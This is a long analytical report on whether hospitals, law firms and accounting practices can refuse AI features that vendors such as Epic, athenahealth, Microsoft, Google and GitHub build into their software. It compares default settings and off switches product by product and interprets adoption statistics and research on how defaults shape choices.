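A local test can show which users find an AI feature useful. Lin (2026), in *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, a doctor's notes from Epic's user conference, describes how Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system in Connecticut, assessed the risks of Epic's chart summary and then piloted it with real users. Use in outpatient clinics dropped quickly, but the inpatient team was delighted because the tool drafted exactly the account of a patient's hospital stay that they wanted. A single default, on or off, would have been wrong for one of these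 groups.

Other hospitals run formal experiments. UCLA tested chart summaries in a trial before deciding how to introduce the tool across its health system (UCLA, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*). NYU Langone, a New York health system, plans to turn on a drafting tool for some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they take (Becker's Hospital Review, *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*). Measuring several outcomes is sensible, because a hospital that tracked only how often staff used a tool could easily keep a bad one. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital workflows and found that workload, speed, adoption and safety did not consistently improve together.

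This is a strong argument about hospitals like Stanford. Critics can accept nearly all of it and still object that a committee can only use the switches the vendor has built. If Stanford's reviewers found that an AI feature was unfair to some patients and had no off switch, they could complain to Epic, and Epic would probably listen, but a smaller customer might get the same reply as the QuickBooks users.

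### Organisations with no governance staff

Governing AI well takes a lot of work. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals ask vendors for data on bias, test tools on local data, audit them regularly for bias and train staff to use them in their particular roles (*New guidance on responsible use of AI*, 2026). A *JAMA* article summarised by OR Manager (2025) warns that such guidance may be "aspirational" for many hospitals. A small community hospital is more likely to buy a ready-made product and trust the vendor's assurances, which could increase its legal risk.

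Even organisations with IT departments struggle to keep up. J.D. Whitlock, chief information officer of Dayton Children's in Ohio, says in *Opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* (2026) that vendors release AI features faster than many health systems can absorb them, which can lead to paralysis or rushed decisions. Belmont's hospital in Tallahassee had already picked a handful of AI tools to start with, but held them back while staff got used to a new record system. This approach works as long as the tools stay off until the hospital activates them.

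At Alder Street, the practice manager would be responsible for governance. UW Health offers a free guide to running trials like its own, but with only three doctors, the clinic couldn't learn much from one. If the manager never reviews a feature, the clinic will use whatever setting the vendor chose. The default therefore matters most in practices with the weakest governance, which are the same small practices that vendors say benefit most from built-in AI.

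Defenders can fairly reply that Alder Street wouldn't have properly tested a separately purchased scribe either, and that the vendor can test on a scale no clinic could match. Pennic reports that athenahealth works with thousands of clinicians who try its tools before general release. A small practice may well be safer relying on the vendor's testing than on its own judgement after a demonstration.

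But accepting this answer means no longer claiming that the customer is in control. A small practice would have to trust the vendor, as most of us trust the maker of a lift, and we have good reason to trust lifts because independent inspectors check them. It matters more to Alder Street than to Stanford whether anyone independently checks default-on AI.

### Where the positions part

The critics, the vendors and the defenders of governance disagree partly about values, such as whether people deserve a choice they would rarely use. They also disagree about facts:

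- **Who can switch each feature off?** The vendors' case needs a doctor to be able to ignore the AI, and the governance case needs an administrator to be able to disable it. A feature that runs in the background might allow neither.
- **Does use show that people want the AI?** Vendors think it mostly does. Critics expect use to fall where people have an easy way out.
- **How many organisations evaluate the AI they already have?** If only large hospitals do, governance can't replace a careful default for everyone else.
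- **Do professionals keep checking AI that is always there?** A small saving in time could be a bad bargain if doctors, lawyers or accountants stop noticing errors.
- **Do patients and clients know about the AI, and can they get the same service without it?** A benefit to the doctor doesn't settle this, and neither does a hospital committee's approval.
- **Does anyone outside the vendor check the product on behalf of customers who can't?** Regulators are the obvious candidates.
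- **Did customers' refusals ever make a product safer?** If vendors fix faults just as quickly without them, losing the power to refuse costs less than critics fear.

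## Who can switch the AI off, product by product

Who can switch off each AI feature is mostly a question of settings and price lists. Five questions cover what a customer needs to know about a product:

- Is the AI on when it arrives?
- Who can switch it off?
- Does the vendor sell a cheaper version without it?
- Does the setting survive the next update?
- Does switching the AI off remove anything else?

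Who can switch the AI off varies widely by product, even between two health record systems. It is also easier to find out for some products than for others. Microsoft and Google publish instructions for administrators, while athenahealth mostly publishes marketing pages that describe its customers' control in general terms, which is weaker evidence than a named setting that a customer can open and try.

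### Epic: off until the hospital activates it

Epic has 43.7 percent of the American market for acute-care health records. In August 2026 it offered 120 AI features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Hospitals have started using them at different times. Ask Emmie, an assistant that uses patients' records to answer their health questions, went live in March at Sutter Health, which had helped test it, and in July at Community Health Network. Houston Methodist became the first to use Epic's charting AI for bedside nursing in March, and ten more health systems were using it by August.

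Hospitals received these features on different dates, which fits Idem Labs' description of Epic's AI as inactive until the hospital turns it on. If Epic switched the features on itself, hospitals would probably have received them at the same time, as athenahealth's practices do. Hospitals can still refuse these features by leaving them off.

The dates can't show that every Epic feature works this way, because hospitals announce tools they have decided to launch and would be unlikely to announce a small background feature that came switched on with a quarterly upgrade. Only a list of Epic's default settings would show which features, if any, arrive switched on.

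It is also unclear whether a hospital can refuse Epic's AI at purchase. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Penn State Health "signed on" for the full AI suite, which suggests that the suite is optional, but Idem Labs describes the AI as part of the standard contract. Both could be right if Epic includes some tools and charges extra for others.

Switching off one feature may soon affect another. Seth Howard, a vice president at Epic, told customers in August that the new tools were "a single integrated system" rather than separate features. In Epic's redesigned office visit, Emmie talks with the patient beforehand, and then Emmie and Art, the clinicians' assistant, draw up a list of topics for the doctor. A hospital that left Emmie off would presumably get a list without the information from that conversation.

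Fierce Healthcare also reports that Epic plans to add Curiosity, a model that predicts what will happen to patients, to its health record in March 2027. Twenty organisations are working to validate the model first. The release will be a good test of Epic's practice, because Epic could either switch Curiosity on for every hospital or let each one activate it.

### athenahealth: installed for everyone, with toggles

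athenahealth's customers have no say in whether the AI reaches them. Its AI features are "automatically installed, clearly identified, and available to all", according to athenahealth's *Artificial Intelligence in athenaOne®*. The same page promises that customers can toggle them on or off. Brient (2025), in *Helping physicians focus on patients with smarter AI*, written for the company, says updates arrive automatically three times a year. Brient says practices can set the toggles according to their comfort with AI or their "organizational readiness", so the company seems to have both individual doctors and whole practices in mind. athenahealth's *New capabilities in AI-native athenaOne® EHR* is more specific, saying that clinicians can turn AI agents on or off within each workflow.

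The most prominent of these features is athenaAmbient, the scribe that athenahealth released in August 2026. The company planned to begin user testing in February, according to *athenahealth adds ambient scribe, AI copilot to EHR* in Becker's Hospital Review. If testing started on time, general release followed about six months later.

athenaAmbient is part of what the company calls the AI-native encounter, a version of the patient visit in which AI also suggests diagnoses and orders. Clinicians can toggle this on and off, according to athenahealth's *athenaOne®* (2026). They can also choose Ambient Notes instead, but that product uses AI scribes too, so choosing it is not a refusal. The toggle is. A doctor who distrusts the scribe can leave it off and keep using the same health record.

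It is harder to tell what happens with AI in the back office. In its spring 2026 release, athenahealth announced that AI would:

- work out the copay, the share of the bill that the front desk collects from the patient;
- extract patients' details from plain-text documents and classify notices of hospital admissions, discharges and transfers;
- remove advertisements and spam from the queue of incoming faxes.

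The announcement mentions no off switch for any of these. The company's general promise about toggles may cover them, but a practice manager would have to ask the company whether it does.

Without a switch, staff could refuse some of this AI more easily than the rest. A receptionist who doubts a copay can check it against the patient's insurance details, because the amount is on the screen. A fax the AI wrongly classes as spam is harder to catch, because it never appears in the queue. Staff would have to know where the software puts these faxes and look through them regularly, which would use up much of the time the AI saves.

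athenahealth's materials also leave open whether the toggles start on or off, since installing a feature doesn't have to mean activating it. They don't say whether a toggle that a practice has switched off stays off after an update. A practice that wanted no AI would in any case have to look for new toggles three times a year.

The athenahealth scribe costs nothing extra and every practice gets every update. The company advertises the absence of "version decisions" as a benefit. A practice therefore can't buy an older version or save money by going without the AI. The only way to avoid buying the AI is to choose another vendor.

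A practice that switches off the AI scribe today seems to lose very little, since the doctor can write the note another way. But athenahealth says it is building AI as "the operating layer of the clinical experience" and not as a feature. It plans to add AI triage of the clinical inbox later in 2026. If more routine tasks come to depend on that layer, a practice would lose more by turning it off.

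### Microsoft 365: one assistant, many switches

Microsoft 365 is common in all three professions, and Microsoft offers organisations two assistants for it with similar names. Microsoft 365 Copilot needs a paid licence, at $30 per user per month (Barry, *Microsoft Pulls Free Copilot. Here's What Happens Next*), so an organisation can refuse it by not buying it. Copilot Chat comes at no additional cost with most business subscriptions, and Microsoft pins it to the navigation bar by default for most eligible users.

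Business customers have no obvious way to refuse Copilot Chat when they buy a Microsoft suite. When Microsoft (2026) raised the price of many of its business suites in July, it listed Copilot Chat among the additions that justified the increase. The company said in the same announcement that it would still sell suites with or without Teams, its meeting software, but it mentioned no suite without Copilot Chat. Some households, though, can buy a plan without Copilot.

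Office Watch's *Microsoft Announces Global Microsoft 365 Price Increases What It Means for You* reports a price increase of 16.7 percent for Business Basic, from $72 to $84 a year, and 12 percent for Business Standard. The price of Business Premium didn't change. The increase also pays for security and management tools, so these figures don't isolate what customers are paying for AI.

An administrator can remove Copilot Chat, but not with a single switch. Microsoft sets out four steps:

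1. Unpin Copilot Chat, which removes it from the navigation bar in Outlook and Teams.
2. Restrict the Copilot app in the main admin centre, which covers the app itself, Outlook and the web.
3. Restrict it again in Teams, which has separate controls.
4. Set a policy for Edge, Microsoft's browser.

An administrator can easily stop too early, because staff can still open Copilot Chat at its web address after the unpinning step. The setting that controls whether users can get Microsoft's own apps doesn't cover Copilot, though it sounds as if it should. Blocking the app for the whole organisation also removes it for staff with paid Copilot licences. An IT department can manage these steps, but they may be harder for a small accounting firm, where the administrator may be a partner who fits the job around preparing tax returns.

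Microsoft 365 customers can refuse the AI, but refusing seems to take more effort than many people will make.

### When a Microsoft setting lasts

Microsoft's setting for unpinning Copilot Chat still works in Outlook and Teams, but it no longer removes Copilot Chat from the navigation bar of the Copilot app. Microsoft made this change on 25 July 2025 for customers in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, and on 28 January 2026 for everyone else. The setting now does less than it did when some administrators chose it.

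A bug can also make AI look available after a customer has switched it off. Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* describes a bug that showed Copilot Chat in Outlook to some US government customers whose administrators had blocked it. Microsoft has fixed the bug.

Removing the Copilot app from a computer is more durable because Microsoft has promised not to reinstall it, which implies that the automatic installation happens only once on each device. Microsoft also doesn't automatically install the app on computers that use its Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, the slower of its update schedules. On a shared computer, though, the app becomes available to everyone who uses the machine, including people who never had it before.

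The European exemption from automatic installation depends on where the customer is based, not where the computer is. Microsoft gives the example that the app can be installed automatically on an American customer's computer in France, but not on a French customer's computer in the United States. Customers based in the EEA can still choose to install the app themselves.

An archive of Microsoft's notices shows that the company first announced the installation of the Copilot app in September 2025 and revised the notice five times before the rollout in June 2026. An administrator who wants neither the app nor Copilot in Word and Excel has to opt out of the installation and separately block Copilot in those programs.

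### Refusing Copilot one program at a time

Professionals can turn off Copilot in many Office programs without an administrator. Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that supported versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote have an "Enable Copilot" box, which users have to clear in each program and on each device. The older version of Outlook for Windows has no such box, and Microsoft has given no date for adding one.

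Another method is to turn off the privacy setting that allows Office to analyse a document's content. This should block Copilot in Office, but it also removes other functions, such as suggested replies in Outlook. Removing the Copilot button from the toolbar is easier, but this doesn't disable Copilot, which may still appear when the user right-clicks.

Some employees also need an administrator's help to switch the AI off. Purdue University's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps* begins with a change by an administrator, which can take up to 24 hours, and then gives steps for the user. Users have to repeat the steps for the privacy setting in every program.

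Microsoft has also removed AI from users who had not asked it to. Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users* reports that users without a paid licence would lose Copilot Chat inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote under a change announced for spring 2026. Microsoft postponed the change by a month, according to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026*.

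Barry adds that the removal applied to the largest customers. Those with fewer than 2,000 users would keep Copilot Chat in these programs, with slower performance at busy times and prompts to upgrade. A large hospital would get Word without free AI whether it wanted that or not, while a small law firm that didn't want the AI would have to switch it off. This suggests Microsoft sets its defaults partly according to what it hopes to sell.

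Microsoft can also set defaults cautiously. Copilot Chat can send search queries to Bing to improve its answers. Microsoft leaves this on for ordinary organisations unless they change the policy, but in its cloud services for US government agencies and the Department of Defense, it is off until an administrator turns it on. A law firm might also want it off for its clients' matters, and can turn it off by changing the policy.

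### Google Workspace: the switch depends on the plan

Google Workspace is the clearest example of customers losing the ability to refuse AI at purchase. Google used to sell its Gemini AI for Workspace as an add-on, which firms could choose not to buy. In January 2025 it began adding these features to its Business and Enterprise plans and stopped selling the business add-ons separately. Educational organisations can still buy their add-ons.

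Whether customers can refuse AI now depends on the settings their plan includes. Gemini is on by default in Gmail, Docs, Drive and other services. According to Google, administrators can switch it off for individual services on the Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus plans and some education plans. Google's earlier instructions listed only the two Enterprise plans, so Google has since extended the option to some education plans, but not to the Business plans that a small practice is more likely to have.

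Administrators on other plans have cruder controls. They can turn off the separate Gemini app, but this doesn't affect the AI inside Gmail and Docs. They can also turn off Workspace's "smart features", a broader setting required for Gemini in these services. Individual users can turn smart features off for themselves. A bookkeeper on a Business plan can therefore refuse Gemini, but only by giving up other smart features.

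Even the Enterprise switch can leave files in Drive open to Gemini. Google warns that if Gemini is off in Drive but on in Gmail, someone in Gmail can still ask it about a file in Drive. A law firm that turned Gemini off in Drive, probably to keep it away from clients' files, would have to turn it off elsewhere too.

Soon after the change, small customers complained that they had no switch to turn the AI off. Lireo's *Google Workspace Admins May Need to Contact Google Support to Enable Options* describes a Workspace customer whose paid Gmail account began inserting phrases into messages in January 2025. The customer looked for a switch and learned that only the more expensive Enterprise plans had one.

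In a forum thread, *Ability to disable Gemini Features for Customers on Business SKU*, people with Business Standard and Business Plus accounts said Google's support staff had made the switch available when asked. Someone else pointed out that customers on an old plan with no support had nobody to ask. These are only a few users' reports and don't establish what Google does for Business customers today. If they are accurate, Google could already give these customers the switch but reserved it for those who paid more or asked.

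### Legal and accounting software

Among companies that make software specifically for lawyers, HeinOnline still has the strictest policy. Customers can't disable its AI summaries, so a law library can't remove them even if it thinks students shouldn't rely on them.

The two dominant research services also have AI assistants: CoCounsel for Westlaw and Protégé for Lexis+. *AI and the legal profession*, a guide by Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage from the Australian law firm Allens, discusses both alongside specialist tools such as Harvey and Legora. It advises companies' legal departments to test AI on specific problems before investing and warns against long commitments to any one provider.

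This advice assumes that a legal department can choose whether to buy the AI, which may well be true of CoCounsel and Protégé as separate tools. But the guide is about choosing legal AI, and it doesn't cover firms that want to keep their research service without the assistant. Such a firm would need to ask whether it can renew without the AI, at what price, and whether its librarian can switch the AI off for everyone. The answers may differ between Westlaw and Lexis+, and between a firm's current contract and its next one.

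Kozaris and colleagues also report from experience that lawyers are much more likely to adopt AI when it works inside programs they already use, such as Outlook and Word. The settings in Microsoft 365 therefore matter more to law firms than they might seem to, since a firm that turns down every specialist legal tool can still have an AI assistant next to its email.

Judging by its user forum, the accounting software QuickBooks lets users turn off at least some AI features, but doing so can mean losing something else. For example, users had to give up the new banking page to avoid the AI that categorises transactions. Forum posts can't establish what every QuickBooks plan allows now, or whether a bookkeeper who goes back to the old page can stay there.

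None of this evidence covers the accounting programs Xero and Sage, the professional tax packages, the legal practice software Clio or the document management systems that law firms use. Guessing from similar products would not be safe, because even Epic and athenahealth, which both sell health records software to American doctors, release AI in nearly opposite ways.

### GitHub: a standing refusal

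A recent change outside the three professions shows what a better switch could look like, one that leaves AI features off when the customer does nothing. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, sells businesses an AI assistant that is also called Copilot. In November 2025 it confirmed that if a company hadn't configured a Copilot policy, the matching policy for each organisation within the company would default to disabled (GitHub, 2025). The aim was to keep features restricted unless an administrator deliberately enabled them or delegated the decision.

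Less than a year later, GitHub did the opposite. On 24 September 2026, it gave administrators 28 days to choose a default for Copilot features, according to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026). From 22 October, any generally available feature that an administrator had not configured would follow that default, which was "Enabled" unless someone changed it. GitHub had already announced a similar change for the AI models that Copilot runs on in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). From 26 August, unconfigured models would follow a default that was also set to on.

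The consultancy Convective objected that a default that switches itself on is "a change nobody reviewed". In *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, it was most concerned about a policy that lets Copilot reach tools and data outside the code. It advised companies with no process for reviewing new AI to choose "Disabled", since they could still turn on features one at a time. Convective sells help with such settings, but the advice is sensible and costs nothing to follow.

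GitHub gives administrators who choose "Disabled" unusually strong control. It leaves unconfigured features off and requires an administrator's approval for future ones. By contrast, Microsoft's deferred track only delays new features by 30 days, and athenahealth's toggles, as the company describes them, apply to existing features.

GitHub also keeps any explicit choice an administrator has made, so a feature they have refused stays off. Before the switch-on, the settings page showed administrators how many policies they had not yet configured. GitHub kept unfinished features opt-in and, regardless of the default, left models outside its data-retention agreement off until someone chose them. A health records vendor could similarly turn on a scribe by default but wait for permission before letting AI file a patient's letters.

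The weakness is that all these protections depend on somebody opening the settings. In a company where nobody did, GitHub's AI came on.

### The products compared

The table covers three of the four kinds of refusal. It omits refusal by patients and clients because they can refuse only what the professional or the administrator can switch off. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't settle the answer, so the customer may still have a choice.

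| Product | On when it arrives? | Refusal at purchase | Refusal by the administrator | Refusal in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Apparently not, for the main features | Unclear | Yes, by not activating a feature | Clinicians can leave summaries unread |
| athenahealth | Installed for everyone; starting position of toggles unknown | No | Promised in general; unclear for back-office AI | Yes for the scribe; unclear for back-office AI |
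| Microsoft 365, Copilot Chat | Yes | No business suite without it announced | Yes, in several steps | Mostly, program by program |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, paid licence | No, the customer must buy it | Yes | Yes | Mostly, program by program |
| Google Workspace | Yes | No, for Business and Enterprise plans | Per service on Enterprise and some education plans; otherwise through broader settings | Yes, by turning off smart features |
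| HeinOnline summaries | Yes | Unknown | No | Only by not reading them |
| Westlaw with CoCounsel, Lexis+ with Protégé | Unknown | Probably for the AI as a separate tool; unknown for the research service | Unknown | Unknown |
| QuickBooks | Apparently, for some features | Unknown | Some features, according to forum posts | Some features, according to forum posts |
| Clio, document management systems, Xero, Sage, tax packages | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
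| GitHub Copilot, for comparison | Yes, for unconfigured features since 22 October 2026 | Yes, by not buying Copilot | Yes, including future features | Unknown |

The strong claim, that customers cannot refuse the AI, is best supported at purchase. athenahealth and Google include AI in the ordinary subscription, as Microsoft did with Copilot Chat, and none of them advertises a cheaper business plan without it. Administrator controls are the strongest evidence against the claim, because most of the products for which we know whether administrators can switch the AI off have some form of switch.

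Small customers have less control over whether the AI is on. A hospital that uses Epic can leave a feature inactive, and a large company can pay for Google's Enterprise plan or have its IT staff follow Microsoft's steps for switching the AI off. A three-lawyer firm on a Google Business plan can't turn off Gemini without losing its other smart features. The vendors could fix much of this by giving small customers the controls that large ones already have.

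## What adoption figures show about choice

In 2025, 81 percent of American hospitals used some form of AI, according to Richwine and colleagues. That figure could be high because hospitals wanted AI or because most of them left on whatever came with their software. To find out, we need to know which hospitals counted as users and what they had to do to get the AI.

### What the hospital surveys count

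Most national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital technology. The association asks the person who knows most about each hospital's IT to respond. Just over half of hospitals reply, and researchers weight the answers to represent the rest. Since one person answers for the whole hospital, a hospital with one AI tool in one department counts as a user, just like one with AI in every clinic.

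In the 2024 survey, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI inside their EHR. This kind of AI estimates how likely an event is, such as a patient's return to hospital after discharge. Generative AI was less common. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of 2,174 hospitals used it inside the EHR and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year. In the 2025 survey, 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI, and 73 percent used ambient scribes.

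The share of hospitals using generative AI inside the EHR rose quickly, from 31.5 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. The 77 percent figure for 2025 also includes AI outside the EHR, so comparing it with the 2024 figure overstates the growth. The reported share using predictive AI inside the EHR fell from 71 to 57 percent over the same year, but hospitals probably didn't abandon it, because the analysts left out "don't know" answers in 2024 and counted them as non-use in 2025.

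A hospital's choice of record system makes a large difference to whether it uses AI. In 2024, 90 percent of hospitals using the leading record system had predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of those using other systems. For generative AI, Everson and colleagues found adoption rates of 48.8 percent at Epic hospitals, 15.6 percent at those using Oracle, and 3 percent at those using the smaller vendor CPSI. Part of the gap could come from the kind of hospital that buys Epic, but when Richwine and colleagues allowed for size, ownership, profit margins and other differences, Epic's customers were still about 20 percentage points more likely to use either kind of AI.

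Epic may make AI easier to adopt, or hospitals that want AI may be more likely to choose Epic. The survey can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it had no question about whether the AI was on or off when it arrived.

Low adoption figures are also hard to interpret. In 2024, 16.3 percent of independent hospitals used generative AI, compared with 38.5 percent of hospitals in larger systems. Because the survey covered hospitals' plans but not their reasons, it doesn't show whether an independent hospital without AI examined and refused it or never had the money or staff to consider it.

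### Built-in AI and AI that hospitals chose separately

In survey data, 80 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had models from their EHR developer, and about half had models from another company. This fits the critics' view that AI arrives inside the platform.

Among hospitals using generative AI in 2025, 85 percent had tools from outside companies and 61 percent had tools from their electronic health record (EHR) developer, so many had both. The source also depended on the task. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77 percent relied only on their EHR developer, but 83 percent of those with a chatbot for patients relied only on other sources. Idem Labs' estimate that most AI deployments come with the EHR contract could be right for some uses and badly wrong for others.

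Ambient scribes are the best example of AI that hospitals chose separately. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) used Epic's own records to find which of its customers had adopted any of 12 scribes. All 12 came from other companies, so each health system that adopted one had to choose it. By June 2025, 62.6 percent of hospitals on Epic had adopted one. This figure slightly overstates adoption because it includes hospitals still installing a scribe and counts every hospital in a health system if the system had adopted one.

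Epic released its own scribe in February 2026, after these figures were collected. If hospitals now drop the scribes they chose and use Epic's, it may be because they prefer it or because they don't want to pay for a second one. Later surveys could show how many hospitals switch, but they would need to include a question about the reason.

Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI from their EHR developer reported about 2.5 more uses of AI, from a list of 16, than other hospitals that use AI, after adjusting for hospital characteristics and other sources of AI. This may be because built-in tools are more convenient. Hospitals may also look less closely at a tool that needs no separate purchase, as Idem Labs argues.

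These figures cover only hospitals, and law and accounting firms could be quite different. A survey of either profession would need to ask where the AI came from, because a partner who says the firm uses AI might mean a research tool it chose after a trial or a Copilot button that appeared in Word.

### Available, switched on and used

Professional software can include AI features that are switched off, or that are switched on but not used. At Alder Street, the chart summaries are off and one doctor never starts the scribe, but a vendor could still count the whole clinic as a customer "live with AI".

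Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows how far apart these measures can be. On 15 January 2025, it gave an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians at once, as Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, describe. They tracked its use until the end of March:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinicians given access | More than 2,400 |
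| Clinicians who had used it at least once | 1,223, or about half |
| Clinicians who had used it in the last 30 days | 1,032, or about 43 percent |
| Visit notes written with it in the final week | 20.1 percent |

In a national survey, Vanderbilt would count as one hospital using an ambient AI scribe, yet its clinicians wrote four out of five notes without it. They didn't have to opt out to avoid it, because a clinician has to start each recording.

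Only some of the clinicians who didn't use the AI scribe had refused it. Some didn't want AI writing their notes or thought their own method already worked well. Others had Android phones, which the scribe didn't support, or hadn't found time to set it up. Some didn't know they had it, despite emails, posters and screensavers.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed people who had used the scribe, and 90.9 percent of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose it. This is good evidence that some clinicians value it a great deal. But only 22.1 percent of those surveyed replied, and nobody surveyed the clinicians who had never tried it.

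The share of eligible visits where clinicians use a scribe may matter more than the number of users. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, on a similar project at the Cleveland Clinic, notes that some of a scribe's benefits increase with that share. A doctor who tried it once counts as a user but probably gets very little from it.

In February 2026, Epic said that 85 percent of its customers were live with generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. This figure is harder to interpret because it counts organisations and combines Epic's assistants for clinicians, patients and billing. A hospital where no doctor uses AI could presumably be counted if its billing office does.

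Epic also said that its chart summaries were used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November. To show what share of the summaries were used, Epic would need to publish how many its software produced and what it counts as use. In UCLA's trial, clinicians interacted with about one in seven summaries.

### How much a default changes what people do

Researchers have studied defaults for decades, mostly outside software. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out choices. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the results, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

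The results varied a lot around the average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets of results, no clear effect in ten, and a negative effect in two. They worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults work:

- **Ease:** changing the setting takes effort.
- **Endorsement:** people take the default as a recommendation.
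- **Endowment:** people treat the default as something they already have and don't want to give up.

Defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation (endorsement) or felt that they already had the default option (endowment). If AI defaults work this way too, making the off switch easier to find would not remove their whole effect. A new doctor who finds AI chart summaries already on might reasonably assume that the hospital recommends them.

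Published research can exaggerate an effect if studies that find nothing go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warned that their test was unreliable when results varied this much.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) made a later and much larger correction, using a different and broader collection of studies that covered many ways of steering people's choices. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. *How well do nudges work* places defaults in a group called "decision structure". The average for that group fell from 0.58 to either 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, and the evidence did not establish whether it was above zero.

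Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this result depends on the correction's assumption that the true effects are spread evenly around their average. Since 91 percent of the observed effects were positive, that assumption implies that researchers left many negative ones unpublished. But perhaps there were few negative effects to publish, and most nudges do a little while some do a lot. Using a method without this assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for positive results, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate is narrower in scope because it excludes the negative results.

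Neither reanalysis isolates defaults, so the 27-point average may be too high, but nobody has shown by how much. I would not apply it to an AI feature anyway, because the effect varies so much from one decision to another.

The closest evidence on software comes from web browsers. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 people, nearly all of them Google users. The researchers offered one group $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, then left them alone. Of the Google users who accepted, 60 percent were still using Bing after two weeks and 46 percent after two months, although switching back would have taken very little effort.

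Some of these people had changed their minds. Among those who kept Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. In the argument about AI, critics can cite the people who stayed with a product they hadn't come to prefer, and vendors can cite those who found they liked something they would not otherwise have tried.

### A model of wanting and not bothering

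A simple model shows why adoption figures are hard to interpret. Let *p* be the share of people who want a feature, and *s* the share who never change a setting. Assume people who want the feature are as likely to leave settings alone as people who don't.

Suppose a share *p* of customers want the feature and, whether or not they want it, a share *s* never change a setting. If the feature is on by default, it stays on for everyone who wants it and for those who don't but never change a setting, a share of *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. If it is off by default, only customers who want it and are willing to change a setting have it, a share of *p*(1 − *s*).

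Suppose 40 percent of people want the feature and 90 percent never change a setting. Then 94 percent will have the feature if it is on by default, and 4 percent will have it if it is off by default. The vendor could report near-universal adoption or near-total indifference without changing the product or what people think of it.

The 90 percent figure is only an illustration. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34 percent of users in their experiment were persistently inattentive. With that value for *s*, the same feature would be on for 60 percent of people if it were switched on by default and 26 percent if it were switched off by default.

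In this model, adoption is at least the share of customers who want the feature when it is on by default, and at most that share when it is off by default. Epic's 85 percent is therefore better evidence of demand than the same figure would be from a vendor that switches AI on for everyone. If Epic's features stay off until a hospital activates them, at least 85 percent of its customers wanted one enough to turn it on. But those who wanted it were the hospitals' decision-makers, and their doctors may have felt differently.

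### What Firefox's 1 percent means

About 1 percent of Firefox users turned off all the AI and 3 percent turned off particular features in the months after Mozilla added its off switch, AI Controls, according to Enzor-DeMeo. These figures do not show that the other 99 percent were happy to have AI in their browser.

When the AI is on by default, very different levels of demand can produce the same opt-out rate. The people who turn it off are those who don't want it and are willing to change a setting. Their share of users is (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), where *p* is the share who want the AI and *s* is the share who never change a setting. This comes to 1 percent if 99 percent of users want the AI and everyone is willing to change settings. It also comes to 1 percent if only half of users want the AI and 98 percent never change a setting.

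| Want the AI (*p*) | Never change a setting (*s*) | Have it if on by default | Have it if off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 99% | 1% |

Mozilla would see the same figure in both cases. The cases differ only in the last column, which Mozilla could not observe without giving some users a browser with the AI turned off.

Including the people who turned off particular features doesn't help much in working out how many users want all the AI features. If they are a separate group, 4 percent of users rejected at least some of the AI. That could happen if 96 percent want all of it and everyone is willing to change settings, or if half want all of it and 92 percent never change a setting.

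The model also simplifies the choice Firefox users were making. Enzor-DeMeo says most found translation useful and were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI. A user who likes translation but dislikes chatbots has a reason not to turn everything off, and one who never opens an AI feature may see no reason to look for the switch.

Enzor-DeMeo cites a Pew survey in which 59 percent of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This supports his view that people don't love AI, but we can't infer *p* for Firefox from it, because people can distrust AI companies and still want a web page translated.

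### Whether hospitals test what they use

A hospital that tests an AI model on its own patients' data before switching it on makes a better-informed choice than one that relies on the vendor's figures. In 2023, a little over 60 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. By 2024, these figures had risen to 71 and 57 percent. Everson and colleagues, using the same 2024 survey, reported 66 and 53 percent for that year.

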